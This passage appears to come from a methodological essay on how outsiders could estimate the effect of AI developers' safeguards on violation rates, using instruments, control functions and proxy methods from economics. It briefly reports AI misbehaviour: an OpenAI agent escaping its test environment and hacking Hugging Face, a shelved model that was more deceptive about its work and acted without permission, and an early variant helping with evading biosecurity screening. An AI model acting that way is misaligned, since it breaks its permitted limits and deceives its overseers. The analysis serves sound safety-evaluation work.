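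A separate problem arises when an analyst records the safeguard D at only a few levels. If the levels are none, basic and strict, there are three average outcomes to find, but a two-valued instrument gives only two equations. *Matching Points* (Feng 2020) gets extra equations by finding covariate values that offset the instrument's effect on the choice. The method worked for the returns to education, with living near a college as the instrument and parents' schooling as the covariate. It failed when the instrument was a lottery for places in the American preschool programme Head Start, because the lottery affected choices so much more than any covariate did that no offsetting values existed. A binding safety rule might also affect developers' choices too strongly for any covariate to offset.

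Ranks also let an analyst use instruments that don't work in two-stage least squares. An industry standard might make careless developers more cautious and very cautious ones less so, leaving average D unchanged. Cherodian and Tchuente (2026), in *Distributional Instruments*, prove that the rank can still identify average effects in this case. They also build a linear instrument from the percentiles of D at each Z, and write that it remains relevant even if average D is the same at every Z. That can't be right if the averages are exactly the same, because no function of Z alone would then be correlated with D. An analyst would have to use the ranks themselves and assume that the standard left developers in the same order.

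### Hidden risk and willingness to spend

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 reflected both worrying test results and a wish for practice. More generally, a developer's choice reflects the model's hidden risk, H, and the developer's willingness to spend on safety, C. Having two causes may violate the single-cause condition, depending on how H and C combine with the instrument.

Suppose first that

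D = Z + H + C

where H and C average zero and are independent of Z. The residual is H + C, so it mixes the model's risk with the developer's budget. This turns out to be harmless. If H and C are independent of each other and each is equally often −1 and 1, a residual of 2 means that H is 1, and a residual of 0 means that H averages 0. Hidden risk is on average half the residual at every value of Z. If U is 3H, the coefficient on the residual will be 1.5 instead of 3, but the coefficient on D will be correct. The sum H + C acts as the single hidden cause.

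Now suppose that

D = CZ + H

Here Z might be the amount of cheap computing power on the market, which developers turn into safety training in proportion to their willingness to spend. Let H and C be independent normal variables with standard deviations of 1, and let C average 1. (D is measured from an industry norm, so it can be negative.)

| Z | Standard deviation of D | Average H when D is one standard deviation above its mean |
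|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 |

An unusually high choice is entirely a sign of risk when Z is 0, but mostly a sign of a big budget when Z is 2. The same rank or residual therefore means different things at different values of Z.

Suppose the true violation rate is 60 − 4D + 3H, so each unit of D lowers the rate by 4 points in every release. An analyst holds the rank at one standard deviation above the mean and compares Z = 0 with Z = 2. D rises from 1 to 4.24, which lowers the violation rate by 12.9 points, but average hidden risk (H) also falls from 1 to 0.45, which lowers it by another 1.7 points. The apparent effect is therefore −4.5 per unit of D. When the rank is held at one standard deviation below the mean, average hidden risk rises with Z, and the apparent effect is only −1.8. The safeguard works equally well for everyone, but the analyst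 would conclude that it works much better for developers who use a lot of it.

Two-stage least squares still gives −4 in this case, because the effect is constant and H is unrelated to Z. It breaks down when the effect varies with willingness to spend. The matching term becomes

Cov(B, D | Z) = Z Cov(B, C) + Cov(B, H)

which changes with Z unless B and C are uncorrelated. They could easily be correlated, for example if the companies with the most money also have the engineers who get the most out of a unit of safety training.

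A more complex control function would not help. Kasy (2011), in *Identification in Triangular Systems Using Control Functions*, studies this form of choice, D = η₁ + η₂Z with two hidden causes, and shows why the rank fails as a control. He also proves that, apart from special cases, no function of D and Z that is invertible in Z can serve as a control in that model. For a control to depend on the hidden causes but not on Z, those causes must produce a one-dimensional family of responses to the instrument Z. Kasy concludes that the assumptions needed "seem hard to justify in most applications".

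He remarks that the condition holds only if knowing a developer's choice and its instrument value would be enough to predict what the same developer would have chosen at any other instrument value. An analyst can ask whether this is true of real companies. It is true if D = Z + H + C, since one more unit of Z always adds one unit of D. If D = CZ + H, one more unit of Z adds C units of D, so the prediction also requires knowing C. For example, a rich company with a safe model and a poor company with a risky one might both use 5 units today, but cheaper computing power would lead the first to add far more.

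By this test, the control function looks doubtful for price changes and subsidies, because a developer's budget affects how much it responds to them. It looks better for a requirement that adds about the same amount of work for everyone. The spread of D gives a partial check. If every developer responds equally, D should be as spread out at one value of Z as at another. A spread that grows with Z suggests that the control function may fail, but doesn't prove it, because the spread also grew in the price example, which had only one hidden cause. An equal spread is only mildly reassuring, because differences in C and H could offset each other.

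Recording more than one choice could help. Kasy shows that there can be as many hidden causes as endogenous choices, if there are at least as many instruments. The method in Gunsilius (2018), *Point-identification in multivariate nonseparable triangular models*, also requires the number of hidden causes to match the number of choices, but it can work with fewer instruments. An analyst who knew both a release's safety training and its developer's spending on outside testing might be able to separate risk from budget. But this requires more data on each release, and outsiders already struggle to measure one safeguard well.

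### When the test result determines the safeguard

So far, the developer's choice has affected the violation rate, but the rate has not affected the choice. Many developers instead test a model, add safeguards, and test again until the result is good enough. Suppose three models would have violation rates of 40%, 60% and 80% without safeguards, and each unit of safeguard lowers the rate by 4 percentage points. A developer that wants a rate of 20% uses 5, 10 and 15 units. All three releases then score 20%, and regressing Y on D gives a slope of zero. A public test that resembles the developer's own would make the safeguard look useless, because the developer gave each model just enough of it to reach the same rate.

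An instrument can still recover the effect if it changes the developers' target. Suppose a new rule makes some developers aim for a violation rate of 12%, and they have the same three kinds of model. They use 7, 12 and 17 units. Their average D is 2 units higher and their violation rate is 8 points lower, which gives an effect of −8/2 = −4 points per unit. Cheaper computing power would not work as an instrument here, because a developer that always hits its target exactly uses the same number of units at any price.

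The same reasoning works for weaker feedback, as long as the system is linear. Let λ be the number of units a developer adds for each extra point on the test, and let E be its other private reasons:

Y = a + bD + U

D = h + pZ + λY + E

Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for D gives

D = (h + λa + pZ + λU + E) / (1 − λb)

Y no longer appears on the right-hand side, so D is again a linear function of Z plus a residual, which is now (λU + E)/(1 − λb). If Z is unrelated to U and E, it is unrelated to this residual, so the ordinary control function and two-stage least squares both estimate b. Blundell, Kristensen and Matzkin (2013), in *Control Functions and Simultaneous Equations Methods*, note that linear systems with additive errors can always be rewritten this way.

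Feedback does weaken the instrument, because the safeguards that Z prompts improve the test result and the developer then sees less need to add others. With b = −4 and λ = 0.25, the denominator is 2, so Z moves D half as much as it would without feedback.

In nonlinear systems this rewriting may be impossible. Blundell and Matzkin (2014), in *Control functions in nonseparable simultaneous equations models*, work out exactly when it is possible and call the condition *control function separability*. After solving the two equations for D, the analyst must be able to write

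D = s(Z, K), where K depends only on U and E

So the hidden risk and the developer's other reasons must combine into one number, without involving Z. Blundell and Matzkin prove that this is necessary and sufficient under standard smoothness and monotonicity conditions. They call it a strong condition and warn that if it fails, control-function estimates "may be severely inconsistent", meaning badly wrong even in an enormous sample. In one of their examples, about a consumer choosing between goods, a small change to the assumed preferences violates the condition.

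Some curved systems do pass, such as one where the violation rate is a curved function of D, plus U, and the developer adds λ units of D for every extra point on the test, however high or low the score. In the solution for D, the hidden causes appear only in the combination λU + E, as before. Blundell and Matzkin give an example with the same structure, in which a couple jointly decides one spouse's working hours and the other's income.

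Developers are more likely to ignore small problems and react strongly to large ones, and this generally breaks the condition. Suppose two developers both use 5 units of safeguards. One has a low violation rate and would not react to a slightly different score, while the other has a high rate and adds 0.25 units for each extra point. An outside event then leads each to add 2 units, before any reaction to the resulting change in its score. The first ends up with 7. If each unit again removes about 4 points, the second stops at 6 because its score improves as it adds safeguards. Their original choices were identical, so no control function built from D and Z can predict the difference.

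Policies with thresholds, such as Anthropic's, produce this kind of uneven reaction, though Anthropic's thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, not violation rates. If a safeguard removes the same number of points from every release, two-stage least squares still works despite the unevenness and needs only an instrument that affects D and is unrelated to U. An analyst who wants to estimate a curve, or effects that differ between models, has to know how the developer responds to its own tests.

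## Events that might shift safeguards without otherwise changing safety

The corrections in the last three sections need an instrument, Z, that changes a developer's safeguards for reasons unrelated to its model's hidden risk. In real data, Z would have to come from an event such as a new law, an accident at another developer or a shortage of chips. For each event, an analyst has to ask whether it changed anyone's safeguards, what else it changed, and whether the developers it affected most had riskier models to begin with. None of the obvious candidates easily meets these requirements. The most promising is probably an accident at another developer, but it works only if some developers had more reason to react than others.

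### Laws and compute thresholds

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. But as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, the law doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework has to contain. A developer that already follows its own published policy could therefore comply without adding any safeguards.

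The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission only gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). This gives developers a reason to strengthen their safeguards, but it isn't evidence that they have done so.

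Published estimates of how regulation affects the safety of AI models are hard to find. The closest study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), is about documents. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and called a change silent if the developer's own account of the revision did not fully identify it. The silent share was 60% across three revisions from before SB 53 took effect and 67% across five from afterwards, although the law requires large developers to justify material changes. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened, removed or relocated them fell from 78% to 72%.

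Zhu makes no causal claim, and the figures wouldn't support one. The two groups of revisions come from different sets of companies, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revisions in both. Anthropic's silent share rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

SB 53 seems to have changed some paperwork. Zhu found that Anthropic promises in its separate compliance framework to provide a justification within thirty days of any material update, in nearly the same words as the law. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and other safety steps whenever they release a new model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. Recorded safeguards could therefore rise just because developers disclose more, which would make each recorded unit look less effective than it is.

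Regulation may also change the models themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation that includes a regulator, assumes that a disclosure rule makes a developer's research 5% less efficient and that an official audit makes it 15% less efficient for three rounds. If a law does slow research, the models it covers will be less capable, and their violation rates may change for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

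Which models a law covers is related to their risk by design. The EU presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider can contest this by showing that the model lacks those capabilities, so less dangerous models above the threshold can be exempted. California's threshold is ten times higher, and in late 2025 only a few models exceeded it. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An analyst who compared covered with uncovered models would therefore attribute a pre-existing difference to the law.

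The other boundaries aren't random either. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised this figure from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opposition to the bill. In Europe, companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, but each developer decides for its own reasons whether to sign, and PPC Land reported that Meta declined.

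A threshold might still be useful if an analyst compared only the models just above it with those just below. König and colleagues describe a study of a language model's vocabulary, the list of text fragments that get their own symbol. The study compared fragments that barely made the list with fragments that barely missed it. The cutoff was arbitrary, and nobody had adjusted a fragment's frequency to get it onto the list.

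AI developers, by contrast, know roughly how much computing power a training run will use, and they can keep it below a legal threshold. In California, the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so additional safety training could in principle push a model over the threshold. Outsiders mostly have to trust developers' figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter complaining that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. There may also be too few models to compare. An early analysis by the United States Studies Centre counted only three that met California's thresholds.

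### Incidents at another developer

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it then strengthened its safeguards, published technical reports and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. OpenAI said this while defending itself against a lawsuit, but the statement is still reasonable evidence that an incident changes safeguards at the company responsible.

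OpenAI can't be part of the analysis because the incident resulted from its models' hidden risk. The instrument depends on other developers having reacted to the incident, and there is little evidence that they did. OpenAI's spokesperson said that every major lab had identified the same challenge, which gives the others a reason to react. The European Commission has asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their safety practices after recent incidents, according to Uuk. Their answers would be useful, but Anthropic has had its own incidents, so its reaction to OpenAI's would be hard to isolate.

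Self-driving cars have a longer record. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, examined 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions. They compared a measure of media-reported incidents in the six months before each event with the six months after, and found no statistically significant change around any event. They consider this null result informative, but it seems weak evidence that the events had no effect, because 57% of the months in their data contained no incidents and comparing such short periods would detect only the largest changes.

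Their data do show how an event can affect the measurement of safety. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, media coverage surged and the incident measure rose by 0.37 standard deviations. Over the same period, the collisions that Cruise had to report to California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. (Even this fall doesn't show that Cruise's cars had become safer drivers, since they were no longer on the road.)

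Something similar could easily happen with AI releases. After the Hugging Face incident, evaluators had good reason to write harder tests for agents that break out of their environments, which would raise measured violation rates. Developers may also have restricted who could use their agents, or spent longer testing them. An analyst could deal with the first problem by using a test written before the incident. Accounting for the other changes would require detailed records of what each developer did.

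### Rivals, techniques, staff, evaluators and chips

A rival's launch could push a developer to release its own model sooner, with less testing and fewer safeguards. Brussels has warned that fierce competition is having this effect, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Anthropic's policy also makes its promise to delay a dangerous model depend on how close its competitors are. Neither the warning nor the policy is a measurement of how competition affected an actual release. A developer in a hurry also has less time to find and fix problems of every kind, so violations could rise even if the recorded safeguard stayed the same. Anthropic's pause in the general release of its new advanced models in November 2026 may have relieved some of the pressure on its rivals, but the safety concerns behind the pause could also have made them more cautious.

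The publication of a new safety technique makes a safeguard cheaper or more effective for everyone who reads about it. Anthropic published a method for training protective classifiers in early 2025 and used classifiers on Claude Opus 4 that May. But the company was developing the technique because it expected its models to become more dangerous, so the timing depended on the expected risk of its own models. The timing is closer to random for other developers, but those with skilled safety teams or worrying test results will probably adopt the technique first. Evaluators may also learn new attacks from the publication and include them in their tests.

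Departures of safety staff look like a worse instrument. Losing the people who build safeguards could weaken them, but staff may leave because they object to how the company is handling a particular model, which ties the departure directly to hidden risk. A departure due to illness would be less likely to have this problem, but one absence would seldom measurably affect a whole release. Public announcements of departures also rarely reveal what happened to any specific safeguard.

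A shortage of outside evaluators might also affect how strongly a developer protects a model. Outside testers' impressions helped persuade Anthropic to protect Opus 4. If those testers had been fully booked that month, Anthropic would have known less about the model and might have protected it less. A scheduling clash could be close to random, but developers can pay more or wait longer to have a worrying model tested, and waiting changes the release date. Transparency reports under SB 53 must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, which doesn't show how much capacity those evaluators had. An analyst would need the evaluators' own booking records, including the requests they turned down.

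Shocks to computing supply have the clearest outside causes. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, and in July Nvidia announced that it expected to resume sales. No Chinese developer's private safety tests prompted either decision. However, developers use chips for almost everything. A shortage might lead a developer to drop a filter that checks every response, but it would also limit the size of the model the developer could train or run. Developers with different budgets would also respond differently, which is a problem for the control function even when the shock is random.

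### When an event reaches everyone at once

If an event affects every developer on the same day, Z is 0 for every earlier release and 1 for every later one, so it contains no information beyond the date. If the regression has a separate constant for each period, Z is an exact combination of those constants and the software has to drop it. Without those constants, the estimate includes the effects of everything else that changed around that time.

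In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and the company suspended testing almost immediately. Because both events happened in the same month, Abraham and colleagues' results give them the same estimated effect, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. The data cannot show how much of the fall to attribute to either event. The same problem arises for AI releases in the summer of 2026, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

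Unequal exposure can help. Let w be a measure of how strongly the event should affect a developer, recorded before it happened, and let T be 0 before the event and 1 after it. The instrument is the product of the two:

Z = w × T

The regression can now combine developer fixed effects with a constant for each period, which removes changes that all developers shared. The estimate then depends on whether the more exposed developers changed their safeguards more than the others did, and whether their violation rates also changed more.

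In this invented example, each unit of safeguard again lowers the violation rate by 4 points. Over the same period, an unrelated improvement lowers everyone's rate by 6 points.

| Developer group | D before | D after | Y before | Y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed (w = 1) | 4 | 8 | 44 | 22 |
| Less exposed (w = 0) | 3 | 4 | 38 | 28 |

A before-and-after comparison of all the developers gives an average fall of 16 points for 2.5 more units, or −6.4 points per unit. That overstates the effect because it includes the unrelated improvement. The more exposed group added 3 more units than the less exposed group, and its violation rate fell by 12 more points, which gives the correct effect of −12/3 = −4 points per unit.

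For two periods, the general formula for the large-sample estimate is

b + Cov(w, ΔU) / Cov(w, ΔD)

where Δ means the change from before to after. The design needs exposure to predict the change in safeguards, so the denominator can't be zero. It also needs exposure to be unrelated to the change in the unobserved causes of violations. The more exposed developers can have had riskier models all along, because only changes matter. But their risk must not have been growing faster for other reasons, no other event can have affected developers in proportion to the same exposure, and the event must not have changed the more exposed developers' models or tests directly. If hidden risk had added 3 points to the more exposed group's violation rate over the period, the estimate in the example would have been −9/3 = −3. (The event also must not change which models get released, a problem for the next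 section.)

For a law, exposure might be the gap between what a developer had already promised and what the law requires. A rough measure could come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements, such as conditions for halting deployment. Six companies' policies had all nine, xAI's had six and Cohere's had four. If SB 53 made companies with gaps catch up, their safeguards should have changed most. An analyst would have to check which of these companies the law covers, and would need older versions of the policies, because METR made its comparison after the governor signed SB 53 and some companies had already updated theirs. The companies with the largest gaps may also have been the least careful, with risks that were growing faster.

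Researchers usually check whether the more and less exposed groups followed similar trends before the event. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australian petitions as a comparison for those in the United States, Great Britain and Canada because their earlier trends were similar. It had 65 weeks of data from before the AI tool arrived. An AI developer that makes four releases a year would provide only about five data points over the same period, too few to rule out many possible differences between the groups' earlier trends.

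It also helps if some AI developers are largely unexposed to the event. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied how software developers' output changed after they adopted AI. Almost all of them had adopted it by early 2026, so the later estimates depended on a small comparison group whose output was also rising. Estimates of the effect ranged from about 1.2 to 1.4 times the original output, depending on the method. If every major AI company took the Hugging Face incident equally seriously, there would be no comparison group.

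Another difficulty is that outsiders don't know when a company starts preparing for a new law. The governor signed SB 53 three months before it took effect, and the EU gave developers a year between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's demand for electricity, measures effects at several intervals before and after each model's release, partly because outsiders don't know when training began either. An accident at another company has the advantage that nobody can anticipate its date.

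### When several safeguards change together

The steps OpenAI listed after the Hugging Face incident were all part of one response. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts organisations' responses to AI incidents into categories including access management, content controls, data governance, model alignment and infrastructure security, and one incident can easily prompt responses in several categories. Laws also bundle measures. A framework under SB 53 has to cover ten subjects, including mitigations, outside assessment and cybersecurity. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include deployment safeguards, and eleven also include measures against model theft.

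Suppose that an event leads developers to add 2 units of safety training and 1 unit of output filtering, and that the violation rate falls by 10 points. If b₁ is the effect of a unit of training and b₂ the effect of a unit of filtering, the analyst knows only that

2b₁ + b₂ = −10

Effects of −4 for training and −2 for filters fit this equation, but so do −1 and −8. Data from more releases would make the estimate of −10 more precise but would not separate the two effects. An analyst who recorded only the training would divide −10 by 2 and report −5, which includes some of the effect of the filters.

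A second event could separate the two effects. If it added 1 unit of each safeguard and lowered the rate by 6 points, then b₁ + b₂ = −6, and solving the two equations gives b₁ = −4 and b₂ = −2. But a second event that added 4 units of training and 2 of filtering would only repeat the first equation with every number doubled. The analyst needs at least as many instruments as safeguards, and the instruments have to change the safeguards in different proportions. Data filtering, reinforcement learning, output classifiers and monitoring would require four valid instruments, and even one is hard to find.

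With a single instrument, an analyst can estimate at most the effect of a defined bundle. Here, the bundle of 2 units of training and 1 of filtering lowers violations by 10 points. This estimate would help a regulator planning a measure that would prompt the same mixture, but not a regulator that wanted to mandate filters alone. The mixture also has to be similar across developers. If some responded to the event only with training and others only with filters, the estimate would describe an average of two different policies.

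### The Hugging Face incident worked through

An analysis based on the Hugging Face incident could use the following definitions. OpenAI's own releases are left out, for the reason given earlier.

| Variable | Definition |
|---|---|
| Y | Share of tasks in which an agent exceeds its permissions, on a test written before 21 July 2026 |
| D | Number of agent protections in force, from a list of ten fixed in advance, such as isolated environments, limited passwords, live monitoring and human approval of risky actions |
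| w | Share of the developer's releases in the first half of 2026 that could run code and use the internet without approval for each step |
| Z | w for releases after 21 July, 0 for earlier ones |
| X | Capability before safeguards, and exposure to EU enforcement after 2 August |

D combines several protections, and counting them treats them as equally important, which they surely aren't. X includes the EU variable because the two events happened so close together. The variable helps only if the developers most exposed to EU enforcement aren't also the ones with the most agents.

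The first stage is

D = developer constant + period constant + pZ + qX + V

The analyst expects p to be positive, because companies with many autonomous agents had the most to learn from OpenAI's accident. If p turns out to be close to zero, the analysis should stop there. Otherwise the second regression is

Y = developer constant + period constant + bD + cX + r(first-stage residual) + e

and b is the estimated effect of one more protection.

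The strongest objection is that w measures something that itself increases hidden risk. Developers with many autonomous agents were probably making them more autonomous every month, which may have made their newer models more inclined to exceed their permissions. Developer constants don't remove this growth, and neither does X unless the capability score captures it. The protections would then look weaker than they are, as in the example where −4 became −3.

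The best reply is to use only models that finished training before 21 July and compare each one before and after its developer changed the protections around it. Each model gets its own constant in place of the developer constant. The incident cannot have affected these models' training, and any increase in risk among newer models no longer affects the comparison. An analyst could also check a violation rate that the protections shouldn't affect, such as how often the model writes disinformation without access to tools. If the more exposed developers' models also changed on that measure, something other than the protections must have changed.

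This reply seems largely successful, but it has considerable drawbacks. Outsiders would need test results for the same model from both dates, and developers can alter a model without announcing it. The estimate would cover only protections added after training, not safety training. And if the model and the test stay the same, so does most of the hidden risk, which means that comparing each model before and after the event removes much of the bias without an instrument. The instrument would then matter mainly where developers had also changed other things for private reasons unrelated to how many agents they had.

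## Inferring hidden risk from developers' spending and correcting for unreleased models

Economists who estimate how much firms produce with their workers and machines rarely have a good instrument either, so many use a control function that doesn't need one. They infer the hidden cause from another decision by the same firm, assuming the firm knew about the cause when it made that decision. For AI, the amount a developer spent on attacking its own model might reveal how risky it believed the model to be.

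### Investment as a sign of productivity

Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, developed the method. Take a firm whose output, y, depends on capital, k, labour, l, and productivity, ω, all in logarithms:

y = β₀ + βₖk + βₗl + ω + ε

Managers know the firm's productivity, ω, but the analyst doesn't. It might reflect the managers' skill or how often the machines break down. The last term, ε, is everything the firm couldn't foresee, plus errors in measuring output. Managers tend to use more labour when they know productivity is high, so the labour coefficient in an ordinary regression includes some of productivity's effect on output.

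Investment, i, offers a way out. A productive firm expects to get more from new machines, so it buys more of them. Suppose that investment depends only on capital and productivity, and always rises with productivity. The analyst can then run the relationship backwards:

i = f(k, ω), so ω = f⁻¹(k, i)

Two firms with the same capital and the same investment must have the same productivity. Putting this into the first equation gives

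y = βₗl + Φ(k, i) + ε, where Φ(k, i) = β₀ + βₖk + f⁻¹(k, i)

As Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, explain, the estimation then takes two steps:

1. Regress y on l and a flexible function of k and i, such as a polynomial. The coefficient on l estimates βₗ. Capital is mixed up with productivity inside Φ, so this step can't estimate βₖ.
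2. Assume that this year's productivity can be predicted from last year's, apart from some news, ξ. The firm ordered this year's capital before the news arrived, so the two should be uncorrelated. The analyst chooses the βₖ that makes them so.

For AI releases, the parts correspond like this. *Red-teaming* means having people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses.

| Study of firms | Comparison of AI releases |
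|---|---|
| Output, y | Violation rate, Y |
| Labour, l | Safeguard, D |
| Capital, k | Features fixed before testing, X, such as model size |
| Productivity, ω | Hidden risk, H |
| Investment, i | Spending on red-teaming, S |

The first step becomes a regression of Y on D and a flexible function of X and S. In the first example's four invented releases, the true effect is −4. Suppose the analyst can no longer see Z but can see spending. The developers of the two safer models, releases 1 and 3, each spent $5 million on red-teaming, and the developers of the two riskier models, releases 2 and 4, each spent $15 million. Holding spending fixed compares release 1 with release 3 and release 2 with release 4. These are the same comparisons as when the first-stage residual was held fixed, and they give −4 without an instrument.

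Red-teaming may lower violations, because developers fix what the testers find. This doesn't distort the estimate of b, because the flexible function absorbs the effect. Spending on *post-training*, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, is a worse proxy for hidden risk. If D is the amount of safety training, much of that spending is the cost of D.

### What spending would have to reveal

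Inferring hidden risk from spending requires that spending always rise with hidden risk. There is some evidence that effort rises with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, describes a 24-hour alignment review before the company put an early version into wide internal use. This was Anthropic's first such review, and the company did it because it was worried by early signs of the model's capabilities.

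A deadline can prevent spending from reflecting hidden risk. If all four developers in the example had to stop at $5 million because the launch date had arrived, spending would be the same for safe and risky models. Holding spending fixed would then have no effect, and the estimate would go back to −2.5. Spending could even fall for the riskiest models, because a developer that has decided to abandon a model has little reason to keep testing it.

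The correction works only if hidden risk is the only factor affecting spending that the analyst can't see. Suppose release 4's developer has its red-teaming budget cut from $15 million to $5 million, but still uses 7 units of safeguard because it already knows the model is risky. Releases 1, 3 and 4 now have the same spending, and no other release matches release 2's. The slope among releases 1, 3 and 4 is −2.5, so the budget cut undoes the whole correction.

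This is the single-hidden-cause condition applied to spending instead of the safeguard. It also requires every developer to follow the same spending rule. Ackerberg and colleagues let the rule vary over time but not across firms. A common rule seems hard to accept when one developer has a hundred times the revenue of another.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview more heavily because of its capabilities, yet judged it the best-aligned model it had trained. High spending on testing may therefore indicate dangerous capabilities in one model and a tendency to misbehave in another. An analyst who studies how often models disobey their users would mistake both for the same kind of risk.

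A testing budget can also reflect a risk only if the developer sets the budget after learning of that risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives dates for one outside test of an OpenAI model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. An early variant, tested without the separate classifiers that check for dangerous biology, had rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of these requests, and released the model on 17 November. If OpenAI had fixed its testing budget before 26 October, the budget couldn't reflect SecureBio's finding, even though the finding clearly led OpenAI to change the safeguards.

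### When developers set spending and safeguards together

The Olley–Pakes method has to discard firms that invest nothing in a given year, because such firms can differ in productivity. Many firms fall into this group, so Levinsohn and Petrin (2003) replaced investment with materials, electricity or fuel, which firms buy all the time. The closest equivalent for AI might be the computing power that a developer uses for automated attacks, because it can rise gradually, while a contract with outside testers may be all or nothing.

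Ackerberg and colleagues found a problem with the first step of both methods. If the firm chooses labour and materials at the same time, knowing the same things, then both depend only on capital and productivity. Once the analyst holds capital and materials fixed, labour can't vary either. The same would happen if a developer looked at its test results and set both safeguards and further red-teaming accordingly:

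D = h(X, H) = h(X, f⁻¹(X, S))

The safeguard is then an exact function of X and S, so comparable releases with equal spending always have the same safeguard. The four-release example avoided this problem only because Z changed the safeguard without changing spending.

Software may not reveal the problem. Suppose that hidden risk is 0, 1 or 2, that developers choose D = 5 + H, and that Y = 60 − 4D + 3H as before. At these three risk levels, spending is $10 million, $15 million and $30 million, and the violation rates are 40%, 39% and 38%. An analyst who adds spending as a linear term, when its relationship with risk is curved, gets a perfect fit and estimates the effect of D as exactly −1, although the real effect is −4.

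According to Ackerberg and colleagues, the first step is valid in only three situations. In AI terms, the first is a random slip in carrying out the safeguard plan, such as a crashed training run that nobody repeats, with no similar slip in red-teaming. The second is a one-off change in the safeguard's cost after the developer has chosen its red-teaming but before it sets the safeguard. In the third, which applies to the Olley–Pakes version, the developer chooses the safeguard before it decides on spending, when it knows less about the risk. SecureBio's timeline has the opposite order, because the findings came before the safeguards.

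Their own method gives up on estimating b in the first step. It would work like this for AI:

1. Regress Y on a flexible function of D, X and S. The fitted values remove the random noise in the test results.
2. Try a value of b. Subtract the effects of D and X from the fitted values, which leaves an implied hidden risk for each release. Predict each release's risk from that of the developer's previous release, and call the remainder news. Keep the b for which the news is uncorrelated with the previous release's safeguard.

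The logic is that a developer couldn't have responded last time to something it learned only this time. The previous safeguard must also help to predict the present one, perhaps because the same team builds both. The method tolerates lasting differences between developers in what a safeguard costs them, which the other two don't. But none of the three survives hidden differences in the cost of the proxy itself, so a cut to the red-teaming budget still defeats them all. (Errors in recording the proxy also bias the new method, though less than Levinsohn and Petrin's in the simulations by Ackerberg and colleagues.)

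The second step depends entirely on an assumption about how hidden risk carries over between releases. Utamaru, an economist at the University of Tokyo, argues that the equivalent assumption about productivity is what identifies the estimates in all these methods. Utamaru instead assumes that three inputs have demand shocks that are independent of one another, which requires data from only one period. For an AI developer, the inputs might be three kinds of safety spending, but their shocks probably wouldn't be independent, because a company that is short of money tends to cut all three.

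### What developers disclose

An analyst would need a spending figure for each release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts on safeguards, outside testing and attempts to get round the safeguards, but none of the headings in its first 90 pages is about spending. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview, but this pays for partners and other participants to use the model, mostly for cyber defence, and doesn't measure the company's own red-teaming.

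The length of testing is sometimes public and might work as a substitute for spending data. SecureBio, for example, took 18 days from first access to final report. But a planned launch date could easily determine how long a test lasts, so this measure has the deadline problem too.

Scores from before the safeguards would again be better than either. Outsiders can sometimes get them. For example, SecureBio also tested an unreleased variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards.

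### Models missing from the sample

Olley and Pakes had a second problem, because unproductive firms closed and disappeared from the data. AI developers likewise hold back some models. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also describes the model as shelved, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay. Either way, a comparison of releases would skip from the predecessor to GPT-6.2 Astra and miss the setback. That makes progress look steadier than it was, and it leaves a gap in the sequence of releases that the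 Ackerberg method needs.

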